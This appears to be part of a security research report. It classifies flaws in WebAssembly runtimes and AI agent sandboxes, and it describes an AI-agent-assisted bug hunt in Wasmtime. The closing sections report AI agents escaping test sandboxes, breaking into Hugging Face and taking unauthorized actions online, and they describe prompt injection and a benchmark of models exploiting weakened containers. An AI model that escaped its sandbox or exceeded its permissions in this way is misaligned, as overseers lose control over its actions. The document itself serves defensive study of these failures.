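Researchers have demonstrated escapes from WebAssembly runtimes. In *Is WebAssembly Really Safe?*, a white paper for the Black Hat security conference, Hai, Wang and colleagues (2022) described a fuzzing framework they had built to find such flaws and noted that few people had looked for them before. But there seems to be no public report of a real attack that escaped from a WebAssembly runtime outside a browser.

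The records for the worst flaws list no attacks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023) shows that the Cranelift flaw is not in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, and that a 2025 assessment recorded no exploitation. It also lists an estimated 2.6 percent chance that attackers will try to exploit the flaw in the next month. For the Wasmer default, Arawa's *CVE-2023-51661* records a published demonstration but no attacks.

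One possible explanation for the lack of reported attacks on standalone runtimes is that attackers have had little reason to try. This is likelier than the more favorable explanation, that they have tried and failed, which nothing supports. Many companies run only modules they wrote themselves, and a flaw in a standalone runtime helps an attacker only if the host accepts modules from strangers, whereas a flaw in Chrome works against anyone who opens a link.

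Some attacks may also have gone unreported. A module that reads a neighbor's memory leaves no new file or process, and the cloud provider that could notice has little incentive to publish. There also seems to be no public search for attacks on these runtimes comparable to Google's for Chrome. If attackers had used the Cranelift flaw a few times before March 2023, the public record would probably look the same.

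The absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that these runtimes are safe, and it doesn't show which kind of flaw attackers would choose. The Java and browser cases suggest that attackers would prefer whatever works reliably with the least effort. To use the Cranelift flaw, an attacker has to know what lies within 34 GB of the guest's memory, while exploiting the Wasmer default required only that the guest open a file.

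## A deliberate search for flaws in Wasmtime

In spring 2026, Wasmtime's developers spent three weeks searching their runtime for flaws using language-model agents, which are AI programs that can read code, run tools and act on the results over many steps. On April 9 they released fixes for 12 flaws, 11 of which the search had found. Six of the 11 were in Wasmtime's compilers, including the only two the project rated critical.

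According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), Wasmtime had never published so many advisories at once, and there were three times as many as in all of 2025. Unlike most collections of flaws, this one comes with a description of where and how people looked.

A user, Flavio Castelli, found the twelfth flaw in ordinary use, not through the search. According to Debian's *rust-wasmtime*, it affected one version, and only the host program could trigger it, by copying a Wasmtime object, deleting the original and then using the copy.

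### Who searched, and how

Shun Kashiwa of the University of California San Diego built the harness for the search, the program that runs the agents and gives them instructions. Chris Fallin of F5 wrote prompts for the compilers, and Alex Crichton of Akamai steered the models toward sensitive and tricky code and led the repairs. Bobby Holley of Mozilla contributed techniques from a similar search of Firefox.

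Agents in the harness first read the code for different compilers and processors and proposed possible bugs. The harness then tried to reproduce each one with a demonstration exploit or a test input. This check matters because a language model can write a convincing description of a bug that doesn't exist. The Bytecode Alliance does not report how many proposed bugs could not be reproduced, or what the search cost.

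The team concentrated on machine-code generation in Wasmtime's two main compilers, Cranelift and the newer Winch, and on runtime code that uses "unsafe" Rust. In unsafe Rust, the programmer, rather than the Rust compiler, is responsible for memory safety.

The team found less after the first week and no new security flaws after the second. The agents also found many minor bugs, including some in libraries that Wasmtime depends on.

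Before the search, Wasmtime's developers already limited unsafe Rust, tested all the unsafe code with a special tool, audited their dependencies and ran random tests continuously. Researchers had also formally verified part of Cranelift. Each of the two compilers had received thousands of hours of engineering work.

### The eleven flaws

| Component | Flaws | Severity | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
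| Winch compiler | 4 | 1 critical, 2 moderate, 1 low | Three confusions of 32-bit and 64-bit values, one outdated numbering of tables |
| Cranelift compiler | 2 | 1 critical, 1 moderate | One read or write at a wrong address, one read of too many bytes |
| Passing strings between components | 3 | 3 moderate | Wrong length, unchecked destination, unchecked alignment |
| Converting values | 1 | 1 moderate | Host crashed on bits it should have ignored |
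| Reusing memory between instances | 1 | 1 low | Runtime skipped a necessary reset |

The outdated numbering in Winch shows how a change elsewhere can break a correct compiler. Somebody changed the numbering that compiled code uses to refer to tables and forgot to update Winch, so a guest could crash the host or modify the wrong table.

The moderate-severity Cranelift flaw made compiled code load eight more bytes than needed on x86-64 processors that lack a particular set of instructions. The guest could never see the extra bytes, but under some settings the load could crash the host. The project had fixed the same mistake in a different instruction in January, according to OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-24116* (2026).

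The string flaws were in the component model, an addition to WebAssembly that lets separately written programs, called components, exchange values such as text. Each component has its own linear memory, so the runtime has to copy a string from one memory to the other and sometimes convert it to another encoding. In one case, the runtime checked a string's length in 16-bit units instead of bytes. A string of 100 units takes up 200 bytes, so the check covered only the first half, and the host could read past the end of the guest's memory.

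In another case, the runtime got an address for a string from the receiving component and wrote there without checking it. The address could be up to 4 GB from the start of the component's memory. By default, Wasmtime leaves the part of that range beyond the guest's memory unmapped, so a write there crashes the host. If an administrator had reserved less memory and removed the guard region, the write could have overwritten the host's data or another guest's.

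Docker's *CVE-2026-34988* explains that the memory reuse flaw arose because Wasmtime's compiler and allocator used different conditions. The compiler used one to decide whether it could rely on memory protection, and the allocator used another to decide whether to reset that protection for the next guest. In certain configurations, a guest could therefore read data left in memory by the previous guest. An earlier advisory describes a flaw in the same allocator with a similar cause.

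Under the sorting rule, all 11 flaws are mechanism errors. The string flaws and the conversion flaw could also be read as host interface errors, because the runtime was copying or converting data on a guest's behalf. That reading gives seven mechanism errors and four host interface errors.

### Two critical flaws and their conditions

Both critical flaws let a guest read or write host memory, but neither worked on every installation.

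| | CVE-2026-34971 | CVE-2026-34987 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Cranelift, the default | Winch, which the host must select |
| Processor | 64-bit ARM | 64-bit ARM; x86-64 only in theory |
| Other conditions | A 64-bit linear memory, with Spectre protections off | None listed |
| Present since | Version 32.0.0 | Version 25.0.0 |
| Memory within reach | Any host memory | About 4 GB after the guest's memory starts, or 32 KB before; possibly any |

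Spectre is a family of attacks that leak data by exploiting a processor's guesses about which instruction comes next. Julia's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the Cranelift advisory, lists 64-bit memories and Spectre protections as on by default, so a host with default settings was safe. Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common combination in production, had neither flaw.

#### Checking one address and using another

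A 64-bit guest can specify addresses far beyond any guard region, so the compiled code has to check each address against the memory's length before using it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), Cranelift calculated the address differently for this check than for the load.

The error concerned shifts. Shifting a binary number left by one place doubles it, and a processor with 64-bit registers drops any bits that no longer fit. ARM processors have load instructions that can shift an index as part of the load, but only by certain amounts. Cranelift should use such an instruction only if the program shifts the index by exactly the same amount. It checked the wrong part of the shift amount, so it also accepted some other amounts.

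Suppose a toy computer has addresses from 0 to 255, and larger results wrap around, so that 256 becomes 0. The guest's memory is 40 bytes long, and the computer's load instruction can double an index once. The guest's code doubles the index 24 five times. The faulty test divides the number of doublings by four and keeps only the remainder, so it treats five doublings as one.

| Step | Doublings | Address | Result |
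|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds check | 5 | 24 × 32 = 768, which wraps around to 0 | Inside the 40 bytes, so the check passes |
| Load | 1 | 24 × 2 = 48 | Outside the 40 bytes |

The bounds check works correctly here, but it checks an address that the load doesn't use. The guest chooses the index, so it can choose which part of the host's memory the load reads. Wasmtime's worst flaw of 2023 came from a similar shortcut.

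Cranelift doesn't produce this kind of load when Spectre protections are on. A host that turned them off, perhaps for speed, also removed the only thing preventing the escape.

#### Leftover bits in a register

The Winch flaw involved 32-bit addresses stored in the lower half of 64-bit registers. Winch relied on the upper half being zero, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026), it wasn't always. If the guest's address is 100 and the lowest bit of the upper half is still set, the processor uses 4,294,967,396 instead, which is 4 GB too far.

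The demonstration worked on ARM whether the host used guard regions or explicit bounds checks. Winch relied on the same assumption on x86-64, but nobody had shown that a guest could exploit it there.

### Why the proof missed the Cranelift flaw

The Cranelift flaw was in code that researchers had formally verified, meaning they had used mathematical proof to check it for all possible inputs instead of a sample.

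Cranelift first translates a WebAssembly program into an intermediate form that is the same for every processor. It then replaces patterns in that form with machine instructions, a step called lowering. *CLIR* (2026), a paper on testing Cranelift, explains that the compiler's developers write these replacements as rules in a special language, with separate files for each type of processor. One rule might replace a shift, an addition and a load with a single load that does all three. To verify the rule, researchers must prove that the single instruction always gives the same result as the original three operations.

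Proof is well suited to catching this kind of mistake, because the faulty rule gave wrong results only for certain shift amounts, which random tests can easily miss. Researchers had proved the rules correct, but they used a mathematical model of Cranelift that was separate from the compiler's source code. When Wasmtime 32.0.0 changed the rules and introduced the bug, nobody updated the model, so the proof didn't cover the rules that users ran from then up to version 43.0.0.

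When the team updated the model, verification flagged the same bug the agents had found. The developers plan to move the verification into Wasmtime's repository and run it on every change to the rules.

Even an up-to-date proof would have covered only part of the code. In one place, the Bytecode Alliance describes Cranelift's code generator as formally verified, but its account of the flaw shows that only the lowering rules were verified. The verification did not cover Winch or the code that passes strings between components. A proof that compares only results might also have accepted the rule that loaded eight extra bytes, since the result was correct. Proofs can cover more than this. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a JIT engine verified down to its machine code.

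### Gaps in the random testing

Wasmtime relies on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers continuously for open-source projects. The service has no 64-bit ARM machines, so neither of Wasmtime's compilers was fuzzed continuously on ARM. Developers ran the fuzzers on ARM only occasionally, while working on ARM changes. Both critical flaws had working demonstrations on ARM. The team called the gap a significant shortcoming, but doesn't know whether continuous fuzzing would have found the flaws.

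The other gap was that no fuzzer produced invalid strings. One fuzzer checked that valid strings arrived correctly, and the developers had written some individual tests with invalid ones. Bytecode Alliance acknowledges that a fuzzer producing invalid strings could conceivably have found all three string flaws. It says the gap existed because checking that a runtime stops a bad program properly has been much harder than checking that it runs a good one correctly.

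The project's existing methods might therefore have found at least four of the 11 flaws without AI. An up-to-date proof would have caught one, and a fuzzer for invalid strings could have caught three. The agents, however, could examine many kinds of code without someone first writing a model or a fuzzer for each.

### How far the search can be trusted

Six of the 11 flaws were in compilers, but this doesn't show that 55 percent of all Wasmtime's flaws are in compilers. The team pointed the agents at compilers and unsafe code, and the agents found flaws there and reported none in WASI. A WASI function that follows a symbolic link out of a directory can be written entirely in safe Rust, so a search aimed at unsafe code would tend to miss it.

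The way the harness confirmed bugs may also have favored mechanism errors. A machine can easily recognize when a program crashes or reads memory it shouldn't, but an agent can't demonstrate a policy error without knowing what the administrator wanted.

The team's expertise also affected the result. Crichton and Fallin work on Wasmtime and chose which parts of it the agents should study. Nobody measured what the two would have found in three weeks without agents. The search is good evidence that experts with these tools can quickly find old flaws in heavily tested code, but much weaker evidence of what the tools could do for a project without such experts.

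New findings stopped after two weeks. The advisories that followed suggest this was because these agents and prompts had found what they could, rather than because few flaws remained.

### Forty-six more flaws by November

The next advisory, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026), came three weeks later and announced a fix for a crash when a guest asked for an enormous table. The flaw had been in the runtime's own code since version 30.0.0.

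By November 13, stack.watch listed 46 Wasmtime flaws published after the April release. The table below sorts them by component, based on the list's short descriptions, and by whether they affected versions that existed in April. Two or three could go in a neighboring row.

| Component | Found by the April search | Published later, already present in April | Published later, only in newer versions |
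|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Component model | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Rest of the runtime | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| WASI | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 23 | 23 |

The April search reported no flaws in WASI, which had at least 13 at the time. The search was most intensive in the compilers, where it found six of at least eight flaws.

The two compiler flaws it missed were serious. CVE-2026-115893 involves an instruction that uses a number to pick a jump target from a list. On 64-bit ARM, if the list had more than about 256,000 targets, Cranelift produced a branch to the wrong place, which a guest could use to jump to other code and escape the sandbox. A list that long takes up about 1 MB, which is roughly as far as ARM's conditional branches can reach, so the branch probably couldn't reach its target. The flaw affected the default compiler, and its description mentions no unusual settings, so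 it may have been more dangerous for ARM hosts than either of April's critical flaws.

CVE-2026-115889 resembles the overflow in Java's image library. Cranelift gives each intermediate value in a program an ID and stores the IDs in a limited number of bits. A large enough function could use up the IDs, and Cranelift would then refer to the wrong value. The newest version in April, 43.0.0, no longer had this flaw, so a search of the current source code would not have found it, but the older 36 series kept it until version 36.0.19.

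Both flaws require a guest of extreme size, which few testers would think to try. Neither seems to be an arithmetic error in a lowering rule, so an up-to-date proof might not have caught them.

#### Files and network connections

The 20 WASI flaws are host interface errors, because each was in a service that the guest could call. Ten let a guest crash the host, exhaust its resources or read a few bytes of leftover memory. The other ten involve file access or network traffic that the host meant to restrict.

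One of the file flaws let a guest erase files that the host had allowed it only to read. The guest could open a file with a request to truncate it, which deletes its contents. The permission check allowed this because Wasmtime's function did not mark truncation as a kind of writing. The flaw affected only hosts that let guests change a directory's contents while keeping its files read-only. Crichton and Hickey (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, rated it high, and the repair took one line. The flaw could also be called a mechanism error, since the function gave the check the wrong information.

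Another flaw involved hard links, which give one file a second name. Wasmtime checked permissions on the directories but not on the files, so a guest could overwrite files that the host had made read-only.

A network flaw is closer to the classic confused deputy. A host can limit which servers a guest may contact. For a web request, the guest was supposed to supply only the path, the part of the address after the server's name, but Wasmtime also accepted a complete address naming a different server. The request still went to the allowed server. If that server was a proxy, it might forward the request to a server the host had forbidden.

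The code for sending short network messages also had a race. The host checked whether the guest was allowed to send to an address, but the guest could change the address after the check and before the message was sent. The double-fetch bugs in V8's inner sandbox had the same cause.

#### Reading the later counts

Neither stack.watch nor Debian records who found the 46 flaws or how, so the flaws can't be credited to AI. In April, the Wasmtime team said it would keep using language models to look for flaws and would require such a search for every new feature at its highest level of support. AI therefore probably contributed, but other people may also have started looking after the April release drew attention to Wasmtime.

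The dates are also a poor guide to when people found the flaws. Stack.watch dates 41 of the 46 between October 22 and November 13, but part of that surge may reflect delays in publishing CVEs. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0223* (2026) dates an advisory about interrupted memory operations to July 31, and the corresponding CVE did not appear until October 2.

Many of the flaws are minor, and some are beyond a guest's control. For example, OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0222* (2026) gives a low severity rating to a mix-up of types between two copies of Wasmtime's engine. The mix-up depends on how the host's programmer combined the copies.

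Still, the mix of origins changed a great deal. WASI accounted for 2 of Wasmtime's 23 advisories from 2021 to 2025, none of the 11 flaws from the April search, and 20 of the 46 that followed. From the April results alone, a reader would conclude that nearly all of Wasmtime's problems were in the mechanism. By November, WASI had more known flaws from 2026 than the compilers.

### Browser engines and the supply of mechanism errors

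Mozilla was searching Firefox for flaws at the same time, and Holley gave the Wasmtime team techniques that had worked there. Bytecode Alliance gives no figures for Firefox, so the two searches can't be compared by component. That spring, Google cut its Chrome bug rewards because of a surge in AI-assisted reports. This is further evidence that flaws in browsers had become easier to find, but it doesn't show what share of those flaws were compiler errors.

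Easier searching should at first make mechanism errors look more common, because it uncovers old mistakes. The critical Winch flaw, for example, dated back to version 25.0.0. If developers fix old flaws faster than they add new ones, the number remaining should eventually fall. Wasmtime's record doesn't show that decline yet. Half of the 46 later flaws affect only version 46.0.0 or newer, which came out after the April search. Some of the affected code may have existed earlier as an experimental feature, but much of it was probably new. Nine of those 23 flaws were in the component model, which was gaining support for running tasks concurrently.

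Fixing a flaw in the source code also doesn't fix it for everyone. After the November advisories, Debian's stable release still offered Wasmtime 26.0.1, with 33 security issues listed as open. That number overstates the danger, because the package contains only the Cranelift library. The list also includes the critical Cranelift flaw, which did not exist until version 32.0.0. Java users were slow to patch too.

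Attackers can run the same kind of search. The Wasmtime harness confirmed bugs by producing working demonstrations, and one that reads memory outside the sandbox is a large part of an exploit. But the agents don't change which hosts a flaw affects. An attacker who found the critical Cranelift flaw would still have needed an ARM server that accepted strangers' modules and had its Spectre protections turned off.

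## Flaws and incidents in AI agent sandboxes

Companies run AI agents in sandboxes because agents write code and run it before anyone has read it. They build most of these sandboxes from older parts, such as virtual machines, containers and JavaScript libraries, and these parts fail in familiar ways. Much less has been published about these failures than about Java's, and vendors wrote most of it.

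### What an agent has to be allowed to do

A coding agent asked to fix a failing test has to read the project, edit files, install packages, and run the test, which is an arbitrary program. It may also look up an error message online or file a report through an outside service. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which the freedom to choose commands with little supervision makes agents useful but also lets anyone who hijacks one do damage.

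The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restricts writing more than reading. According to Anthropic's documentation, shell commands in the sandbox can write only to the working folder and its subfolders, but by default they can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders. Their network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests. According to an older version of the documentation, the proxy relays requests only to approved domains, and every program the agent starts has the same limits. A hijacked agent could therefore read a password file outside the denied folders, and the network rules are the main safeguard against it sending the file elsewhere.

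Agents also call outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A tool server is a program that offers tools, such as one for reading files, and runs with its own permissions. Limits on the agent's shell do not apply to a server that runs separately. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues more generally that sandboxing is effective only if it covers all the relevant effects of what runs inside. It recommends separate limits for each tool, with no access to credentials unless someone grants it.

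*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes how an agent can use a credential without holding it. The agent's virtual machine contains only a placeholder for the key, and a proxy on the host inserts the real key when a request goes to the right server. A hijacked agent could still misuse the account while it is running, but it could not copy the key and use it later.

### The layers in use

Anthropic sandboxes each product differently. InfoQ (2026) reports that code from the claude.ai chat service runs in a temporary gVisor container on separate servers, while Claude Code uses the operating system's own restrictions, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine, according to Forkast. Two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms are outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they still work if the agent gains full control inside the machine. *Externalization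 in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents like OpenAI's Codex as running each task in its own cloud sandbox, with its own copy of the files.

Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it affects every container on the host, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel. gVisor falls between the two. It acts as the guest's kernel and intercepts its system calls, the requests a program makes to a kernel.

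Each layer has its own rules, enforcing code and services, as the table shows.

| Layer | Policy | Mechanism | Host interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Which disks, devices and networks the guest gets | The processor's separation of guest and host memory, and checks in the program that runs the machine | Emulated disks and network cards |
| gVisor | Which files and networks the guest gets | The interception of system calls | The calls gVisor itself makes to the host's kernel |
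| Container | Shared folders, and whether the container is "privileged" | The kernel's separation of containers, and the code that sets it up | The host kernel's system calls |
| Operating system rules | Which folders are readable or writable | The kernel's checks, and the code that turns settings into rules | Services the agent may still contact, such as the network proxy |
| Language runtime | Which modules the guest may load | The barrier between guest and host objects | The modules themselves |
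| Command and domain lists | The entries, and the user's approvals | The code that compares a request with the list | The programs and sites on the list |
| Tool server | Which folders or accounts the server may use | The server's permission check | The tools it offers |

The size of the host interface varies widely. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that run AI-generated code. Firecracker, which runs the virtual machines in one of them, is allowed only 55 kinds of system call to the host, and gVisor is allowed 84. Docker's standard filter allows a container 361, but one of the products, Daytona, runs its containers without that filter.

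### Twenty published flaws

The table below lists 20 flaws in coding agents, a tool server and software that can confine agents' code, all published in 2025 or 2026. As before, brackets mark a second possible origin.

| Flaw | Product | What went wrong | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59532 | Codex CLI | The model could choose the folder that set the writable area | Mechanism (policy) |
| CVE-2025-66479 | Anthropic's sandbox-runtime | An empty list of allowed domains switched off the network filter | Mechanism |
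| CVE-2025-53110 | File-access tool server | A folder whose name began like an allowed one passed the check | Mechanism (host interface) |
| CVE-2025-53109 | File-access tool server | An error while checking a symbolic link let the request through | Mechanism (host interface) |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | A project's code could run before the user trusted the project | Host interface (mechanism) |
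| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | Loading a project could send out keys before the user trusted it | Host interface (mechanism) |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot, Visual Studio | Command injection | Cannot be determined |
| CVE-2026-22709 | vm2 | Some callbacks escaped a cleaning step | Mechanism |
| CVE-2026-26956 | vm2 | The guest could get the host's process object | Mechanism |
| CVE-2026-43997 | vm2 | The guest could get the host's Object | Mechanism |
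| CVE-2026-24120 | vm2 | The repair of a 2023 escape was incomplete | Cannot be determined |
| CVE-2026-47141 | vm2 | A denylist left out modules that monitor the whole process | Policy (host interface) |
| Fixed in version 3.12.1 | vm2 | The denylist left out the module that starts programs | Policy |
| CVE-2025-31133 | runc | Faulty hiding of protected paths | Mechanism |
| CVE-2025-52565 | runc | A race while attaching the console | Mechanism (host interface) |
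| CVE-2025-52881 | runc | An attacker could redirect runc's own writes | Host interface (mechanism) |
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker | Out-of-bounds write in an emulated device | Mechanism (host interface) |
| CVE-2026-1386 | Firecracker | A startup tool could follow a symbolic link and overwrite a host file | Host interface (mechanism) |
| CVE-2026-45782 | Cloud Hypervisor | Use-after-free in the emulated disk | Mechanism (host interface) |
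| CVE-2026-27211 | Cloud Hypervisor | A disk image could refer to another file on the host | Host interface |

#### Coding agents and tool servers

The sandbox in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer, was supposed to allow writes only in the folder where the user started the session. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), a bug could make the sandbox use a working folder specified by the model instead, so the model could change where it was allowed to write. The block on network access still worked. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59532* describes a fix that sets the boundary based on where the user started the session.

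The Codex flaw counts as a mechanism error because nobody had written the faulty rule. Codex's own code produced it by mistake, and correcting that code was enough to fix the flaw. It looks like a policy error because the operating system correctly enforced the boundary that Codex gave it.

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime puts file and network limits on any program. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reports that the tool did not properly enforce the network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. According to a researcher's account published by CIRCL, the documentation said that an empty list would block all outgoing traffic, but the code started the filter only if the list had at least one entry, so users who chose the strictest setting got no filter.

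INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates this flaw 1.8 out of 10. That seems low for Claude Code, which the researcher says had the same flaw, because its sandbox lets commands read most files on the computer.

The two flaws in the MCP file-access server resemble the payroll examples in the first section. The server should open only files in folders the user has allowed. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a check that accepted any path whose beginning matched an allowed folder. The invented checker that compared only the first letters made the same mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) adds that symbolic links inside an allowed folder could lead outside it. The server did check where a link led, but Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* found that a request could bypass this check because the server handled errors poorly. Both flaws are mechanism errors because a check ran and gave the wrong answer,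 though some analysts would call them host interface errors because the check was part of the service.

The Claude Code flaws arise when a developer opens someone else's project. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts the folder, and the project should have no effect until the user answers. One flaw let the project's code run before that answer. The other let a malicious project obtain data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before the user confirmed trust. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed both flaws in the US vulnerability database. Both count as confused-deputy flaws because Claude Code used the user's rights on behalf of a stranger's project without waiting for the trust check.

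Rashidi describes the Copilot flaw only as command injection, where a program treats outside text as a command. The flaw could come from either a missing check or a faulty check in a service.

#### The JavaScript library vm2

Programs written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, can use vm2 to run untrusted code in their own process. Its design and history resemble those of Java's sandbox. The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* lists seven escapes from 2022 and 2023, the last of which led the maintainer to announce the end of the project. The project resumed in late 2025, and new escapes followed from January 2026.

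The guest and host share a process, so vm2 has to keep the host's objects away from the guest. If one gets through, the guest can often use it to reach others. GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* (2026) reports that guest code could get the host's version of Object, a basic building block of JavaScript, and use it to escape in several ways. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), which affects only version 25 of Node.js, the guest could get the object representing the host process and run commands through it. Java applets had a similar advantage once they held an object of a restricted class.

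The January 2026 flaw involved promises, JavaScript objects that stand for results not yet available. Code can attach callbacks to a promise that run when the result arrives, and vuln.today attributes the escape to callbacks that bypassed vm2's cleaning step. *Vm2 Project Vm2 Vulnerabilities* attributes another escape to an insufficient fix for a 2023 flaw. Stone found the same pattern among zero-days.

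Two vm2 flaws were gaps in its rules. A program can let the guest load some of Node.js's built-in modules, but vm2 keeps a denylist of modules too dangerous to load whatever the program's settings. The list left out child_process, the module for starting other programs, although it blocked others that do the same, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package*. According to the maintainer's advisory on GitHub, the list also left out three modules that monitor the whole process, through which a guest could observe the host's data. The code that applied the list worked in both cases, and a longer list would have prevented the escape or leak.

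#### Containers and virtual machines

The other seven flaws come from Andronchik and Lokhmakov's review. The three in runc, which sets up and starts containers, became public together in November 2025. All three involve how runc attaches files and system folders to a container while an attacker may be changing them. At least three earlier runc flaws had the same cause.

Two of the four flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are memory errors in emulated devices, similar to the flaws in browsers' graphics code. The Cloud Hypervisor disk-image flaw is a real instance of the third payroll example. The image format lets one file take data from another, and Cloud Hypervisor opened the second file with its own permissions.

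Andronchik and Lokhmakov first assumed that Firecracker had no published escape, but they had to revise that, though neither of its 2026 flaws came with a demonstration of running code on the host. In the 24 months to May 2026, they counted four published flaws in runc, all escapes, and three in gVisor, none of which let a guest act on the host. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 flaws in the same period. Every one that an ordinary program can trigger also matters for a container, because a container uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine exposes the host's kernel much less.

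A fifth engine, libkrun, had no published flaws and no fuzzer. The researchers left it out of their ranking because the most likely reason for the lack of published flaws is that nobody had looked for any.

Fixes also take time to reach the products. Engine makers usually published a flaw and its fix on the same day, but in May 2026 Arrakis, a product built on Cloud Hypervisor, was still using a version it had adopted in February 2025, before either of the two fixes existed.

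#### How the twenty divide

Under the sorting rule, 11 flaws are mechanism errors, five are host interface errors, two are policy errors and two have an unclear origin. If every flaw that could be read as a host interface error were counted as one, host interface errors would outnumber mechanism errors 11 to six. The two counts differ mostly because a service's own permission check, or the bounds checks in an emulated device, could be considered part of either the service or the mechanism.

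The total also depends on which entries are included. Six are for the vm2 library, and counting only coding agents and the tool server would give four mechanism errors, two host interface errors and one unclear case.

### Rules that no advisory covers

Only two of the 20 flaws are policy errors, and both were in rules that shipped with a product. Users write many of the rules for their own agents, and advisories don't cover mistakes in those rules, as with Wasmtime.

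Coding agents usually block some shell commands, run others freely, and ask a person or another model to approve the rest. Chen and Lin studied the blocking rules that users write, collecting 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules from GitHub. They had a language model propose other commands with the same effect as the forbidden ones, then ran those in a sandbox to confirm that they worked. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed to block something they were meant to block, depending on which kinds of bypass are counted.

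The study assumes that the agent compares commands with the list perfectly, so every failure it found is a policy error. An operating system offers many ways to do the same thing, but a list matches how a command is written, not what it does. Some list writers didn't know about less common commands, and others left a command off because it has harmless uses. Completing a list would take an average of 217 more commands. A list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code also had a gap.

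These percentages call for some caution because Chen and Lin used the effects of the commands on each list to infer what it was meant to block. A developer who forbids a delete command may only want to prevent accidents, and the list can do that even if a determined attacker could get around it. The tests also covered only file operations.

The approval step, in which the user makes the rules one command at a time, also works poorly. InfoQ, citing Anthropic, reports that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. This suggests that few people study each request, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic then added the operating system sandbox, which cut requests by 84 percent. Rashidi summarizes a survey of 290 misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access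 and constant interruptions. Java developers who faced a similar choice often granted every permission.

Vendors can make the same choice for everyone. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona's code starts every container in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off several standard protections, and that an operator can't change this without editing the source. This is a clear example of a rule that permits too much, but they report no escape that used it, so it isn't in the table.

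Researchers have paid little attention to such mistakes. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agent execution and found that every enforcement method in them assumes the policy is correct.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents reached real outside systems in 2026, and the developers have published the causes.

Anthropic reported four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the model had been told it had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. This is a policy error, because the sandbox allowed a connection that its operators wanted closed, without any barrier failing.

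OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), it had allowed network access only to a proxy for installing software packages, and the proxy had a previously unknown flaw. The flaw is a host interface error because the proxy was a trusted service that the agents were allowed to call.

The barrier meant to isolate the agents from one another also failed in the same incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents shared the package proxy, which was not designed to keep its users apart. This is a policy error in how OpenAI set up the tests, though it could also be classed as a host interface error.

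In another case, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The connection was therefore not an escape, and none of the three origins applies.

Some of these incidents, like Java's seven copied flaws, share an origin, which makes them hard to count. Anthropic's four incidents outnumber OpenAI's one, but all four came from tests built by the same partner. The sources report three causes: a wrong network setting, a flawed proxy and a shared service that should have been separate. Even counted by cause, policy errors make up a far larger share here than among the advisories.

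### How an agent differs from an applet

An applet usually needed little more than a window on the page and a connection to the server it came from, so one strict set of rules could serve nearly everyone. An agent's needs change with each task, so someone has to decide which folders, sites and accounts it may use, and each decision could introduce a policy error. With broad permissions, an agent can also do harm without escaping. An agent allowed to edit a project can ruin it without breaking any rule, and one allowed to post to an approved site can publish private data there.

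In prompt injection, an agent's model follows directions in a web page, code comment or document as if the user had written them. Java could verify an applet's bytecode before running it, but an agent's commands don't exist until the model has read its input. Chen and Lin therefore treat the model and everything it has read as untrusted, and place the boundary just before a command runs. In the Codex flaw, the sandbox took a setting from the untrusted side of that boundary.

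An agent is much like Hardy's compiler because it has the user's authority and takes directions from both the user and the text it reads. If a hijacked agent deletes files in a folder it is allowed to edit, the sandbox can't detect that the user never asked for the deletion.

An agent may also search for flaws itself. Applet authors had to prepare their exploits in advance, and criminals preferred flaws that worked on many computers without adjustment. An agent can test what works on the machine it is already running on, so it could use a flaw that depends on one unusual configuration, which a criminal might ignore. Rashidi cites SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which researchers deliberately weakened containers and found that capable models could identify and exploit the weaknesses. OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in commercial software, and agents found old flaws in Wasmtime when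 its developers asked them to. In the Anthropic incidents, the connection was already open, which suggests that such skill is often unnecessary.

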